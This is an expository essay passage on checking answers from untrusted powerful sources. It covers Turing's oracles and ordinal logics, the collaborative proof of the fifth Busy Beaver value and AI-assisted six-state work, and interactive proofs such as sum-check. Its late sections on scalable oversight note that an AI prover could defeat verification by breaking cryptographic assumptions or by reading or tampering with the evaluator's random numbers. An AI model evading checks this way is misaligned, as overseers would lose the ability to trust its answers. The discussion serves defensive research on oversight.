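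Copeland's argument about lookup tables is more relevant. In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan argue that a real machine could do more than an ordinary computer, even if an ordinary computer could store all the machine's answers in a table. Every real machine breaks down eventually, so it gives only finitely many answers and a table could hold them, but somebody has to fill in the table first. Their example is the Busy Beaver function, which is uncomputable. When they wrote, mathematicians had worked out only four of its values in more than thirty years. If industry or the military needed more values quickly, a machine that supplied them would be worth having, even though an ordinary computer could repeat them afterward. Copeland adds that using the machine may be the only way to calculate the entries.

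That is a strong argument for wanting the box, but it is also a problem for checking. If using the box is the only way to obtain an entry, nobody can check that entry independently, and the evaluator still has to trust the box. Checking answers one by one is useful in an intermediate case, where people can't produce the answer in a reasonable time but can confirm it once they have a proof.

Copeland comes closest to Turing's remark on δ when he discusses noise. Suppose a physical system behaves uncomputably and noise limits its precision. For any given level of precision, some ordinary program may simulate the system. But there may be no mechanical way to get from the program for one level to the program for the next, so each step may take new mathematical insight. Copeland was writing about simulation, but the same could be true of checking. There could be a suitable method of checking every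 answer, but no rule for getting from one method to the next.

### Adding axioms without end

Turing's 1939 paper, which introduced oracles, offers a good test of the reply. It is mainly about what happens when mathematicians keep strengthening their methods of proof, and one of its theorems seems at first to fully support the reply.

The paper divides mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning, and Turing considered them "often but by no means invariably correct". Ingenuity consists of arranging an argument so that nobody can seriously doubt its intuitive steps. In a formal system, people use intuition once, to accept the axioms and rules. After that they need only ingenuity, and a machine can replace even that by trying every legal move.

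Gödel showed that if a system L of axioms for arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Adding the statement "L is consistent" as an axiom gives a stronger system, L₁. L₁ can't prove its own consistency either, and adding the statement that L₁ is consistent gives L₂, and so on. Someone who trusts L has good reason to trust each of these systems. She can also combine the axioms of L, L₁, L₂ and all the rest into one system, Lω, add the statement that Lω is consistent, and continue from there. Mathematicians label the stages with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. Turing called a family of systems of this kind an ordinal logic.

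He proved that one such family is complete for statements of the form "f(x) = 0 for every whole number x", where f is a function computed by a simple kind of program. This means that each true statement of this form has a proof at some stage. "This program never halts" is such a statement, because f(x) can be defined as 0 if the program is still running after x steps and 1 if it has stopped. The family therefore contains a proof for every program that never halts.

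The proof depends on how people describe the later stages. Nobody can write out infinitely many systems, so the description of a stage like Lω contains a program that lists the earlier systems whose axioms that stage collects. In a simplified modern version, the argument for a claim "f(x) = 0 for every x" goes as follows.

1. Write a program that lists L, L₁, L₂ and so on, but tests f on one more number before each new entry.
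2. Let S be the system that collects the axioms of everything on this list, and let S⁺ be S together with the axiom "S is consistent". If the program ever finds a number for which f is not 0, it puts S⁺ on the list. (This is circular but legitimate, since a program can refer to its own text.)
3. Now reason inside S⁺. If the claim were false, S⁺ would be on the list, so S would include the axiom "S is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so S would be inconsistent.
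4. But it is an axiom of S⁺ that S is consistent. So the claim is true.

These steps prove the claim within S⁺. If the claim is true, the program never finds an exception, the list is L, L₁, L₂ and so on, and S⁺ is a genuine stage, the one right after Lω. If the claim is false, S⁺ is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. The proof looks the same in both cases. To know that S⁺ is a genuine stage, the evaluator has to know that f has no exceptions, which is what she wanted S⁺ to prove.

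Writing down S⁺ takes no insight either, since anyone can do it mechanically for any claim of this form, true or false. So if the box supported "never halts" with a proof in some extension of arithmetic, every step could follow from the axioms and the evaluator would still have no reason to believe the answer.

Turing knew this, and pointed out that one could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in his system, if it was true, but that accepting the right extension would amount to assuming the theorem. He had also proved that no mechanical procedure can tell in every case which formulas describe genuine stages. He told Newman that his theorem was "completely useless for the purpose of actually producing proofs", but he valued it as insurance against somebody proving a new incompleteness theorem about the whole family. He added that anyone who set out to prove that a formula described a genuine stage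 would be back inside a single logic, unless their argument was "a kind of propaganda rather than formal proof".

The digits of δ need more than this, because a 1 in δ means that, for every number k, there is a step by which the machine has printed k digits. Turing conjectured that his family would prove all true statements of this more complicated form too. Copeland recounts that the logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it does not, but that a family with a different rule for adding axioms proves every true statement of elementary number theory, including the correct value of every digit of δ. Turing's guess that people might calculate any number of digits is therefore right in the sense that each digit has a proof in some genuine extension, but it is still difficult to recognize which extensions are genuine.

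Ordinal logics do have a more modest use. Turing wanted a system that puts as little strain on intuition as possible and shows clearly which steps rely on it. The ordinal attached to a proof was a short label for how much somebody had to accept in order to accept the proof. In the example above, a machine can check all of the reasoning inside S⁺, so the evaluator has to judge only whether S⁺ is a genuine stage. She may be unable to decide that, but she knows what she is being asked to trust.

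### What Turing meant by an oracle

The oracle in the 1939 paper solves problems equivalent to finding digits of δ. Copeland treats it as a component that works by unknown means, and compares it to the parts of an ordinary Turing machine, whose workings Turing also left unexplained in 1936. Turing once said a universal machine would have to be as big as the Albert Hall, and a few years later electronics made such machines practical. Copeland and Sylvan think oracles could also become practical if physicists find an uncomputable process that engineers can harness.

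Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, rejects this as an account of Turing's ideas. In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?* (2002), he emphasizes Turing's statement that the oracle "cannot be a machine". He thinks the oracle represents the non-mechanical steps in mathematical reasoning, which he compares to intuition. He cites as a precedent the "choice machines" of 1936, which stop and wait for a human operator to make a decision. He also notes that oracles do not appear in Turing's 1948 general survey of machines.

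Turing's text supports Hodges more than Copeland. Turing declines to go further into the oracle's nature, in a sentence that ends by saying it "cannot be a machine". Copeland quotes only the earlier part of that sentence in *The Broad Conception of Computation* and, with Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*. Copeland could answer that by "machine" Turing meant a Turing machine, so an oracle could still be some other kind of device. But Turing never suggested building an oracle, and in *The Essential Turing* Copeland himself treats the oracle's answers as counterparts of the intuitive steps in a proof.

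If Hodges is right, the verification problem applies to people as well as boxes. A mathematician who feels sure that a new axiom is true is in much the same position as the evaluator with the box. She can point to her intuition's past successes, but she has no proof that its next judgment will be correct.

A perfect oracle would not end the search for new methods either. Turing used his earlier argument about δ to show that no oracle machine can determine, for every oracle machine of the same kind, whether it prints forever. An evaluator with a flawless halting box could ask whether programs that consult the box halt, and for some of those questions she would again need a new method.

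### One mind, many machines

After the war, Turing addressed a related argument, which he called the mathematical objection to machine intelligence. A machine that never makes a mistake in mathematics will be unable to answer some mathematical questions. A mathematician who studies the machine can apparently answer some of them, so people seem able to do something that no machine can. Turing replied in 1950 that every particular machine has such limits, but that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. He added that a person might be cleverer than any given machine, but another machine might be cleverer than that person.

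According to Copeland (2008) in *The Mathematical Objection*, this reply and the letters to Newman describe the mind as a succession of machines. A mathematician working within fixed rules is in effect a single machine that produces proofs. When she learns a new method of proof, she becomes a different machine that can produce more proofs. Her mind is therefore equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage, but there may be no single Turing machine equivalent to all the stages together.

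Before the war, Turing did not try to explain how a mathematician gets from one stage to the next. Afterward he wrote about learning and proposed machines that could alter their own instructions, behaved partly at random, and were allowed to make mistakes. Hodges believes Turing was once open to the idea that intuition is uncomputable but dropped it around 1941, after his success with Enigma. Copeland finds no evidence of this change in the texts. He quotes the mathematician Peter Hilton, a wartime colleague and close friend of Turing's, who said that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, he hid it very well.

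Gödel raised the most important question about this picture in conversation with the logician Hao Wang. He asked about the overall plan for developing a race of theorem-proving machines, each more powerful than the last. If the plan is mechanical, he said, "the whole race can be summarised in one machine". That machine would have the same limits as any other, so there would be questions that no member of the race ever answered. If the plan is not mechanical, the race might avoid those limits, but no program could generate the sequence of new methods. Copeland suggests that Turing might have named randomness as the source of anything uncomputable in the process. A random change could produce a sound new method, but it would not show anyone that the method was sound.

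An evaluator who relies on new methods of checking can conclude from Turing's remarks that no single answer need be beyond checking. The theorems of Gödel and Turing show that each fixed method fails in some cases, but they do not identify any answer that every possible method must fail to certify. They also do not show that people will find the methods they need. Turing was hopeful that people would, and said in a 1947 lecture that a mathematician who kept looking for new methods of proof "ought eventually to be able to reach a decision about any given formula". But he had no argument for this, and his own 1950 comment about the lack of proof applies to it.

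There is also no guarantee that people will recognize a sound method. In a lecture around 1951, Turing called the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on entirely new methods. Turing's doctoral supervisor, Alonzo Church, had published a new system of logic in 1932, and three years later two of Church's students proved that it contained a contradiction. Part of the system survived, and Turing used its notation in his letters to Newman.

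Suppose a committee of logicians tried to prevent such accidents by adopting a mechanical rule for approving new methods of checking, and the rule never approved an unsound one. All the methods it approved would together amount to a single machine, as in Gödel's remark, so there would be a program that never halts, but none of the methods could prove this. To cover such programs, the committee would have to approve some methods on its own judgment, which could be wrong.

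## The fifth Busy Beaver number

Between 2022 and 2024, an online group called the bbchallenge Collaboration determined whether each five-state Turing machine halts when started on a blank tape. Most contributors were programmers or students without academic posts. They settled nearly all the machines in large batches, but 13 needed individual proofs.

The problem comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The game uses all the Turing machines with n states whose tape cells hold 0 or 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that halts.

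For n = 2 the answer is 6, and one of the winning machines follows these rules. In state A, it writes 1 and switches to state B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B, it writes 1, then moves left and switches to A if it read a 0, or moves right and halts if it read a 1.

| Step | State | Reads | Moves | 1s on the tape afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | right | 1 |
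| 2 | B | 0 | left | 11 |
| 3 | A | 1 | left | 11 |
| 4 | B | 0 | left | 111 |
| 5 | A | 0 | right | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 1 | right, then halts | 1111 |

No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. This would solve the halting problem for other inputs too, because a machine can begin by writing its input on the tape.

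A single value of S can still be provable, and knowing it gives one method for deciding whether any machine of that size halts on a blank tape. But to prove the value, somebody has to show that every machine of that size either halts within that many steps or runs forever. By 1983 mathematicians had proved that S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collaboration proved that it was.

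### Listing the machines

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can be blank, which makes the machine halt, or hold one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion.

The collaboration reduced this number with a method from Brady's doctoral thesis. The search begins with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, making a copy of the table for each way of filling it. Suppose the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in state A. The machine will then move right over blank tape forever and never use the other nine entries, which settles all 21⁹ (about 794 billion) tables with that first instruction. The search also skips mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states.

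This left 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could have known that number in advance, because the search can drop a branch only after someone proves that the machine there never halts.

### Three ways to prove that a machine never halts

The collaboration uses "decider" to mean a program that takes a machine as input, always finishes, and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Such programs can exist despite Turing's theorem because they may answer "unknown".

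The first decider looks for loops. It runs the machine for a limited number of steps and records the state, the symbol and the position of the head at each step. Then it looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head was in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine will repeat those moves forever. The machine also never halts if the head started both occurrences at the farthest point it had reached in one direction. The tape ahead was blank each time, so the machine will keep making the same moves farther along.

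Most of the other deciders rely on a different argument. A chess bishop that starts on a white square can only move to other white squares, so it never reaches a black one. Similarly, a machine never halts if its starting configuration (state, head position and tape contents) belongs to a set that includes whatever configuration follows each member and contains no configuration in which the machine halts. The set may contain many configurations that the machine never reaches.

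The n-gram decider builds such a set by looking only at the n cells on either side of the head. Take n = 3, and suppose a machine in state B reads 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. Following its table, the machine writes 1, moves right and switches to state C. It now reads 1, with 111 to its left and 00 followed by an unknown cell to its right. The decider checks which three-cell strings starting with 00 it has already recorded on that side. If it has recorded both 000 and 001, it follows both possibilities.

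There are finitely many of these small windows, so the process ends. If the list stops growing and the machine doesn't halt in any of the windows, the machine never halts. If it does halt in one, the decider outputs "unknown", because that window may never occur in the real run.

For 23 difficult machines, contributors supplied certificates in the form of finite automata, simple devices that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Each automaton must accept every configuration from which the machine would eventually halt, and reject the blank starting tape. Finding some of these automata took weeks of brute-force computing, but checking one takes only a short calculation, so nobody has to trust the search. Another 17 machines needed automata that also keep a running total.

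| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-grams | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 0 |
| Automata as certificates | 40 | 0 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 0 | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

### The last thirteen

Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer known online as Skelet, had singled out all 13 remaining machines in 2003. Five of them keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt only if the relation failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt only if one counter overflowed at the wrong moment. The other three, Skelet #1, #10 and #17, have little in common with any other machine.

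Skelet #1 turned out to loop. It behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps and then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps, each time shifted along the tape. The loop decider could have found this in principle, but at a billion steps per second it would have needed more than 10³⁵ years. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki instead used accelerated simulation, which means describing the tape as blocks of repeated symbols, working out rules for how the blocks change over many steps, and applying those rules rather than running the machine. Ligocki announced the result under the title "Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think". Maja Kądziołka then proved it in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

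Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. Its tape encodes a list of whole numbers, with each number n written as n copies of 10 and a single 1 between neighbors, so that 10101110 stands for the list 2, 0, 1. An anonymous contributor called savask worked out how the machine transforms the list. The rules are related to Gray code, a way of ordering binary strings so that each differs from the next in one digit. The machine halts only if the first two numbers are 0 and all the others are even. Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that this never happens, and another anonymous contributor, mxdys, found a different proof and wrote it in almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

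### What the Coq proof covers

mxdys released the complete proof in the spring of 2024. It covers the listing of the machines as well as the deciders, which surprised other contributors, who had thought that Coq would be too slow for this. mxdys proved that the search leaves out no machine that matters and that the deciders never give a wrong answer, and then ran them all inside Coq. The whole check now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

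A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only one file of 121 lines, which contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The proof assumes one standard axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Coq specialists reviewed the work to check that it didn't exploit a bug in Coq.

Earlier work on the problem had been much harder to check. Brady wrote in his 1983 paper on four-state machines that he had examined the last cases in "voluminous printouts" and satisfied himself that none would ever stop. The Coq proof confirms that he was right. Georgiev's program from 2003 left only 43 five-state machines undecided. His answers may have been correct, but he had not certified them, and others could not easily check them because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal.

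Since July 2026, the result has no longer depended on Coq alone. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly newsletter, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate all but two of the machines' proofs into Lean, another proof checker. Translations for the last two, Skelet #17 and then Skelet #1, followed within two weeks.

### How many new ideas it took

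Turing expected that computing more digits of his sequence δ, which records which machines print forever, would keep requiring essentially new methods. The results for five-state machines support this less than one might expect. Two deciders, for loops and n-grams, settled all but 6,654 of the 133 million machines that never halt. The 13 individual proofs use roughly five ideas, since ten of the machines belong to two families. Contributors have reported that a later extension of the decider for repeated blocks also handles the five machines with the linear relation, so not all of these ideas remained special cases.

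A more basic reason for caution is that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, can formalize every technique the proof uses, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes. So a program that listed every possible proof in ZF would eventually have settled every five-state machine without any new ideas, though it would have taken absurdly long. In the terms of Turing's 1939 paper, the contributors supplied much ingenuity but didn't have to accept any new axioms. Their new methods made the proofs findable, whereas Turing's argument about δ concerns methods that prove things the old ones can't.

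Still, more machines need individual proofs as the number of states grows. Three deciders settled every four-state machine, with no individual proofs. For six states, the collaboration had written about 2,000 individual proofs by 2025, and more than 1,200 machines remained unsettled.

### Six states

The five-state deciders also worked on many six-state machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys ran a version of them on 181,851 undecided six-state machines in May 2024, leaving 35,788 undecided. A month later, contributors isolated a machine they named Antihydra. It probably never halts, but nobody knows how to prove whether it does.

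Antihydra is equivalent to a simple game that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after these eight steps the counter is at 10. Antihydra halts if and only if the counter ever falls below 0.

This resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is still unproven. It says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can settle all problems of a more general Collatz type, but people may still be able to settle Antihydra.

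If each number were equally likely to be even or odd, independently of the others, the counter would tend to rise. Let p be the chance that it ever falls one below its present value. Half the time it does so immediately, and half the time it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so p = ½ + ½p³. The relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at 0.618 to the power 1,073,720,885, or about 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. The size of the exponent means that the counter had already climbed above a billion.

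Little evidence about a single answer could be stronger, but it isn't a proof. The numbers come from a fixed rule rather than coin flips, and Blanchard and colleagues mention that bad models of this kind can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt. The collaboration calls machines like Antihydra "Cryptids", and Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) counted 18 recognized six-state Cryptids in *At the Limits of Computability*.

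With six states, even the claim that a machine halts becomes hard to check. The current six-state champion takes more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could confirm that it halts by running it for that many steps. The collaboration proved in Coq that it halts by using rules that each cover enormous numbers of steps.

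The number of undecided machines fell from 1,094 at the start of July 2026 to 797 at the end of September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 608 on 30 October, counting equivalent machines once. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) names the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in the decline. In August, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines. When the August issue of *TMBR* (2026) reported this, contributors had confirmed 2 of the proofs and were still reviewing the other 18.

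Some proofs were conditional. The proof that one machine never halts assumed the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result in number theory that contributors hadn't formalized. In September they found a proof that didn't need the theorem.

Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini models for a different task, finding simple rules that describe what a machine does. Their system runs the machine for five million steps and collects recurring tape patterns. Gemini then writes a short program that predicts how each pattern changes, tests it on tapes it chooses, and tries to prove the rules in Lean. The system found and proved such rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had analyzed before. Whether those machines halt is still open, but the rules reduce the problem to a question about arithmetic.

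Antihydra shows why the extra tests matter. A first program might match every observed change and still leave out the rule for halting, because the counter never falls below 0 in the observed run. More data from the ordinary run might never expose the mistake, but Gemini can discover the missing rule by starting the machine from an artificial tape with the counter at 0 and an odd number.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

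Some larger machines run forever, but even an ingenious mathematician can't prove this from the standard axioms, assuming those axioms are consistent. One example is a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, like the program in Chow's set-theory example. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever. As Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, ZF therefore can't determine the Busy Beaver number for machines of that size either. If the machine has k states and ZF could prove that S(k) had some value b, ZF could also prove that the machine was still running after b steps, and therefore that it would never halt.

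Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia built the first explicit machine of this kind in 2016. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026. Jeff Ketchersid reached 335 states. With help from ChatGPT, a contributor called Mira reached 254 and Elliot Glazer reached 230. On 21 October Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215, the smallest number that BusyBeaverWiki lists. The three smallest machines all have formal verifications in Coq, written by their creators or other contributors with the help of AI models.

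Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" makes it possible to prove immediately that Reshetnikov's machine never halts. Turing studied this kind of addition in his 1939 paper. The smallest machine that needs such an axiom to prove it never halts has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough, and nobody has ruled out that Antihydra, which has six, needs one.

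## A weak checker questions a powerful prover

Coq checked every step of the proof about five-state machines. An evaluator can often do far less work if she asks random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. A simple example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds up the results. For two n × n matrices, this takes n³ multiplications, and no known method reduces the work to the order of n². Freivalds's test checks a claimed product C with about 3n² multiplications. The evaluator picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is the true product, the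 two always agree.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but an untrusted source returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the evaluator picks r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), but Cr = (22, 51), so C is wrong. If she picks r = (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr equal (19, 43), and she misses the error. Two of the four vectors r with entries 0 or 1 expose it.

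A wrong answer passes each check with a probability of at most one half. Suppose C differs from AB in row i and column j, and fix every entry of r except the jth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row i, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

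This probability comes from the evaluator's own coin tosses, so it applies to this answer even if every earlier answer from the source was wrong. It requires only that the source fix C before she picks r. A source that could predict she would always pick (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything, and the check would not detect it.

### Telling two graphs apart

An evaluator can check more kinds of claims if the source has to answer further questions. Leitsch and colleagues give an example using graphs, which consist of points and lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one gives the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two lines at each, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece.

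If two large graphs are isomorphic, the relabeling is a certificate. If they are not, there is no known type of short certificate that works for every pair, and trying every relabeling of 100 points would take about 10¹⁵⁸ attempts. The evaluator can instead question a prover, the party trying to convince her that the graphs differ:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
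3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. She rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the procedure for N rounds.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can answer correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so it contains no information about the coin and the prover can only guess. Its chance of being right N times in a row is 1 in 2ᴺ, which is less than one in a billion for 30 rounds.

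This avoids a weakness of the test set for the halting box, which contained only questions people could already settle. The evaluator also knows the answer to each question here, because she tossed the coin. But nobody can reliably answer her questions unless the graphs differ, so right answers are evidence that they do.

But she can't pass her confidence on to others. A record of 30 correct answers would prove nothing to a colleague, since she could have made it up. A certificate, by contrast, convinces anyone who checks it.

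### Checking a sum too long to add up

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs of this kind in 1985. The evaluator runs in polynomial time and can use random numbers, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. Under the definition in *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, an honest prover must convince the evaluator of a true claim with a probability of at least 2/3, and no prover may convince the evaluator of a false one with a probability above 1/3. These thresholds are arbitrary, because the evaluator can make errors rarer by repeating the exchange and taking the majority result. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents IP, the class of problems that have such proofs, as a probabilistic counterpart of NP.

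The sum-check protocol is the main tool for showing how much such proofs can do. It verifies the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs. MIT's notes use the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ in arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. When each variable is either 0 or 1, the four values add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the sum is 5.

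1. The evaluator asks for the polynomial g₁(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which leaves the first variable open. The true answer is 2x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To match the claim, the prover sends 3x + 1, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5.
2. The evaluator confirms that they add up to 5 and picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 5, for the first variable. Since 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, which is 2 modulo 7, the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2. The true value is 5 + 6 = 11, or 4.
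3. She asks for g₂(x) = f(5, x). The true answer is x + 5, but the prover sends 2x, whose values 0 and 2 add up to 2 as required.
4. She picks a second random number, say 3. According to the prover, f(5, 3) = 2 × 3 = 6. She computes f(5, 3) herself, gets 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and rejects the claim.

The prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers is a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. In the first round that happens only at 0, and in the second only at 5, so the chance of escape is 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7 = 13/49, or about 27%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. For m variables, each with degree at most d, and a prime modulus p, a false claim therefore passes with probability at most md/p.

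With two variables, the evaluator could more easily have added the four numbers herself. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the protocol takes 100 short rounds and she evaluates f only once. If f has degree 1 in each variable and the modulus is a 128-bit prime, a false claim passes with probability below 1 in 10³⁶.

Sum-check also works for logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The sum of the formula's polynomial over all inputs is the number of assignments that make the formula true. A prover can therefore convince the evaluator that a formula with 300 variables has no such assignment by proving that the sum is 0, using a modulus larger than 2³⁰⁰. The evaluator no longer needs a table of all 2³⁰⁰ assignments.

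Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe it is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning strategy may be far too long to write down, but a powerful enough prover could convince an evaluator that one exists. Interactive proofs can support no-answers as well as yes-answers, unlike NP's certificates, because a computer that solves a problem within its memory limit can determine either answer. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive proofs to a model checker, a program that determines whether a system's design meets its specification.

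### What the prover and the evaluator need

In sum-check, a prover that can give only the correct total fails in the first round. The prover must also produce the true polynomial in every round, which in general means adding up exponentially many terms. According to MIT's notes, Shamir's protocol can take the prover exponentially longer than solving the problem would.

In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the computation required with a doubly efficient interactive proof. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation. The evaluator's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the computation's depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes such proofs for AI safety, with a single prover instead of two AI systems arguing against each other.

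*How to Avoid Debate* also defines interactive arguments, which need fewer resources than interactive proofs but are sound only against provers limited to polynomial time. They usually rely on a cryptographic problem that the prover can't solve. This assumption is awkward for scalable oversight, because the check could fail just when an AI system becomes capable enough to break the cryptography. Interactive proofs in the strict sense remain sound however capable the prover is.

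The evaluator has to state her question exactly, as a polynomial f. At the end of sum-check, she computes f at one point herself, and all the earlier checks depend on this step. If f doesn't express what she meant to ask, she may certify the answer to a different question without noticing. When she wants to evaluate a research strategy, she has no polynomial to start from.

She also needs random numbers that the prover can't predict. If the prover in the example had known that she would pick 5 in the first round, it could have sent 5x instead of 3x + 1. The values of 5x at 0 and 1 also add up to 5, and its value at 5 is 25, or 4 modulo 7, which is the true value. The prover could then have answered honestly in the remaining rounds and passed.

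In sum-check, the random numbers only need to be fresh, so the evaluator can announce each one after the prover sends its polynomial. In the graph protocol, the coin toss must stay secret, because a prover who sees it can pass every round. If the AI system can read or tamper with the computer that generates the random numbers, the evaluator may lose both guarantees.

### Checking a program on one input

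In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the same idea to ordinary software, with the program itself as the prover. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. A program checker for some problem receives a program P that always halts, an input I and a number k that sets the level of confidence. It can run P on other inputs as well as on I, and must meet two conditions:

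- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "CORRECT" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P's answer on I is wrong, the checker outputs "BUGGY" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either output. "CORRECT" therefore certifies only the answer on I, and P may have bugs elsewhere. "BUGGY" means, except in rare cases, that P has a bug somewhere, although its answer on I may still be right.

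Without a limit on the checker's running time, every computable problem would have a trivial checker that runs a correct program and compares its answer with P's. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a fast checker to take much less time than solving the problem does, not counting the time P takes to answer.

Their own checker is for programs that compute aᵇ modulo m, the main operation in RSA encryption. It uses the rule aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. In the simple case where m is prime, suppose P is right for at least five-sixths of the exponents in some range but wrong for b. The checker picks a random f and tests whether P's answers for b, f and b + f obey the rule. The answers for f and b + f are probably both right, and if they are, the wrong answer for b breaks the rule.

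The checker can't assume that P is right for most exponents, so it tests P first on very short exponents, then on ones twice as long, and so on. It uses the same kind of rule to reduce each length to the one before. Doubling the exponent's length doubles the number of multiplications needed to compute the power by the usual method, but adds only one stage of testing for the checker.

Graph isomorphism has a checker too. If P outputs "not isomorphic", the checker relabels graphs at random and uses P as the prover. If P outputs "isomorphic", the checker marks individual points and runs P on the marked graphs to work out a relabeling one point at a time, then tests that relabeling directly.

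Researchers have also designed checkers for matrix multiplication, determinants, greatest common divisors, linear programming and the hardest problems in PSPACE. It is a long-standing open question whether the satisfiability of logical formulas has a checker. Sum-check can show that no assignment makes a formula true, but its prover must count satisfying assignments, and a program that outputs only whether one exists may not be able to help with the counting.

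Most of these checkers rely on a special property of the problem. Exponents add up when powers are multiplied together, random relabeling hides where a graph came from, and Freivalds's test works because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A problem without such a property needs a different idea. More general methods exist, and Shamir's covers all of PSPACE, but they can require the program to answer much harder questions than the original. New designs therefore mostly save work, as the new methods for five-state machines do.

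### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

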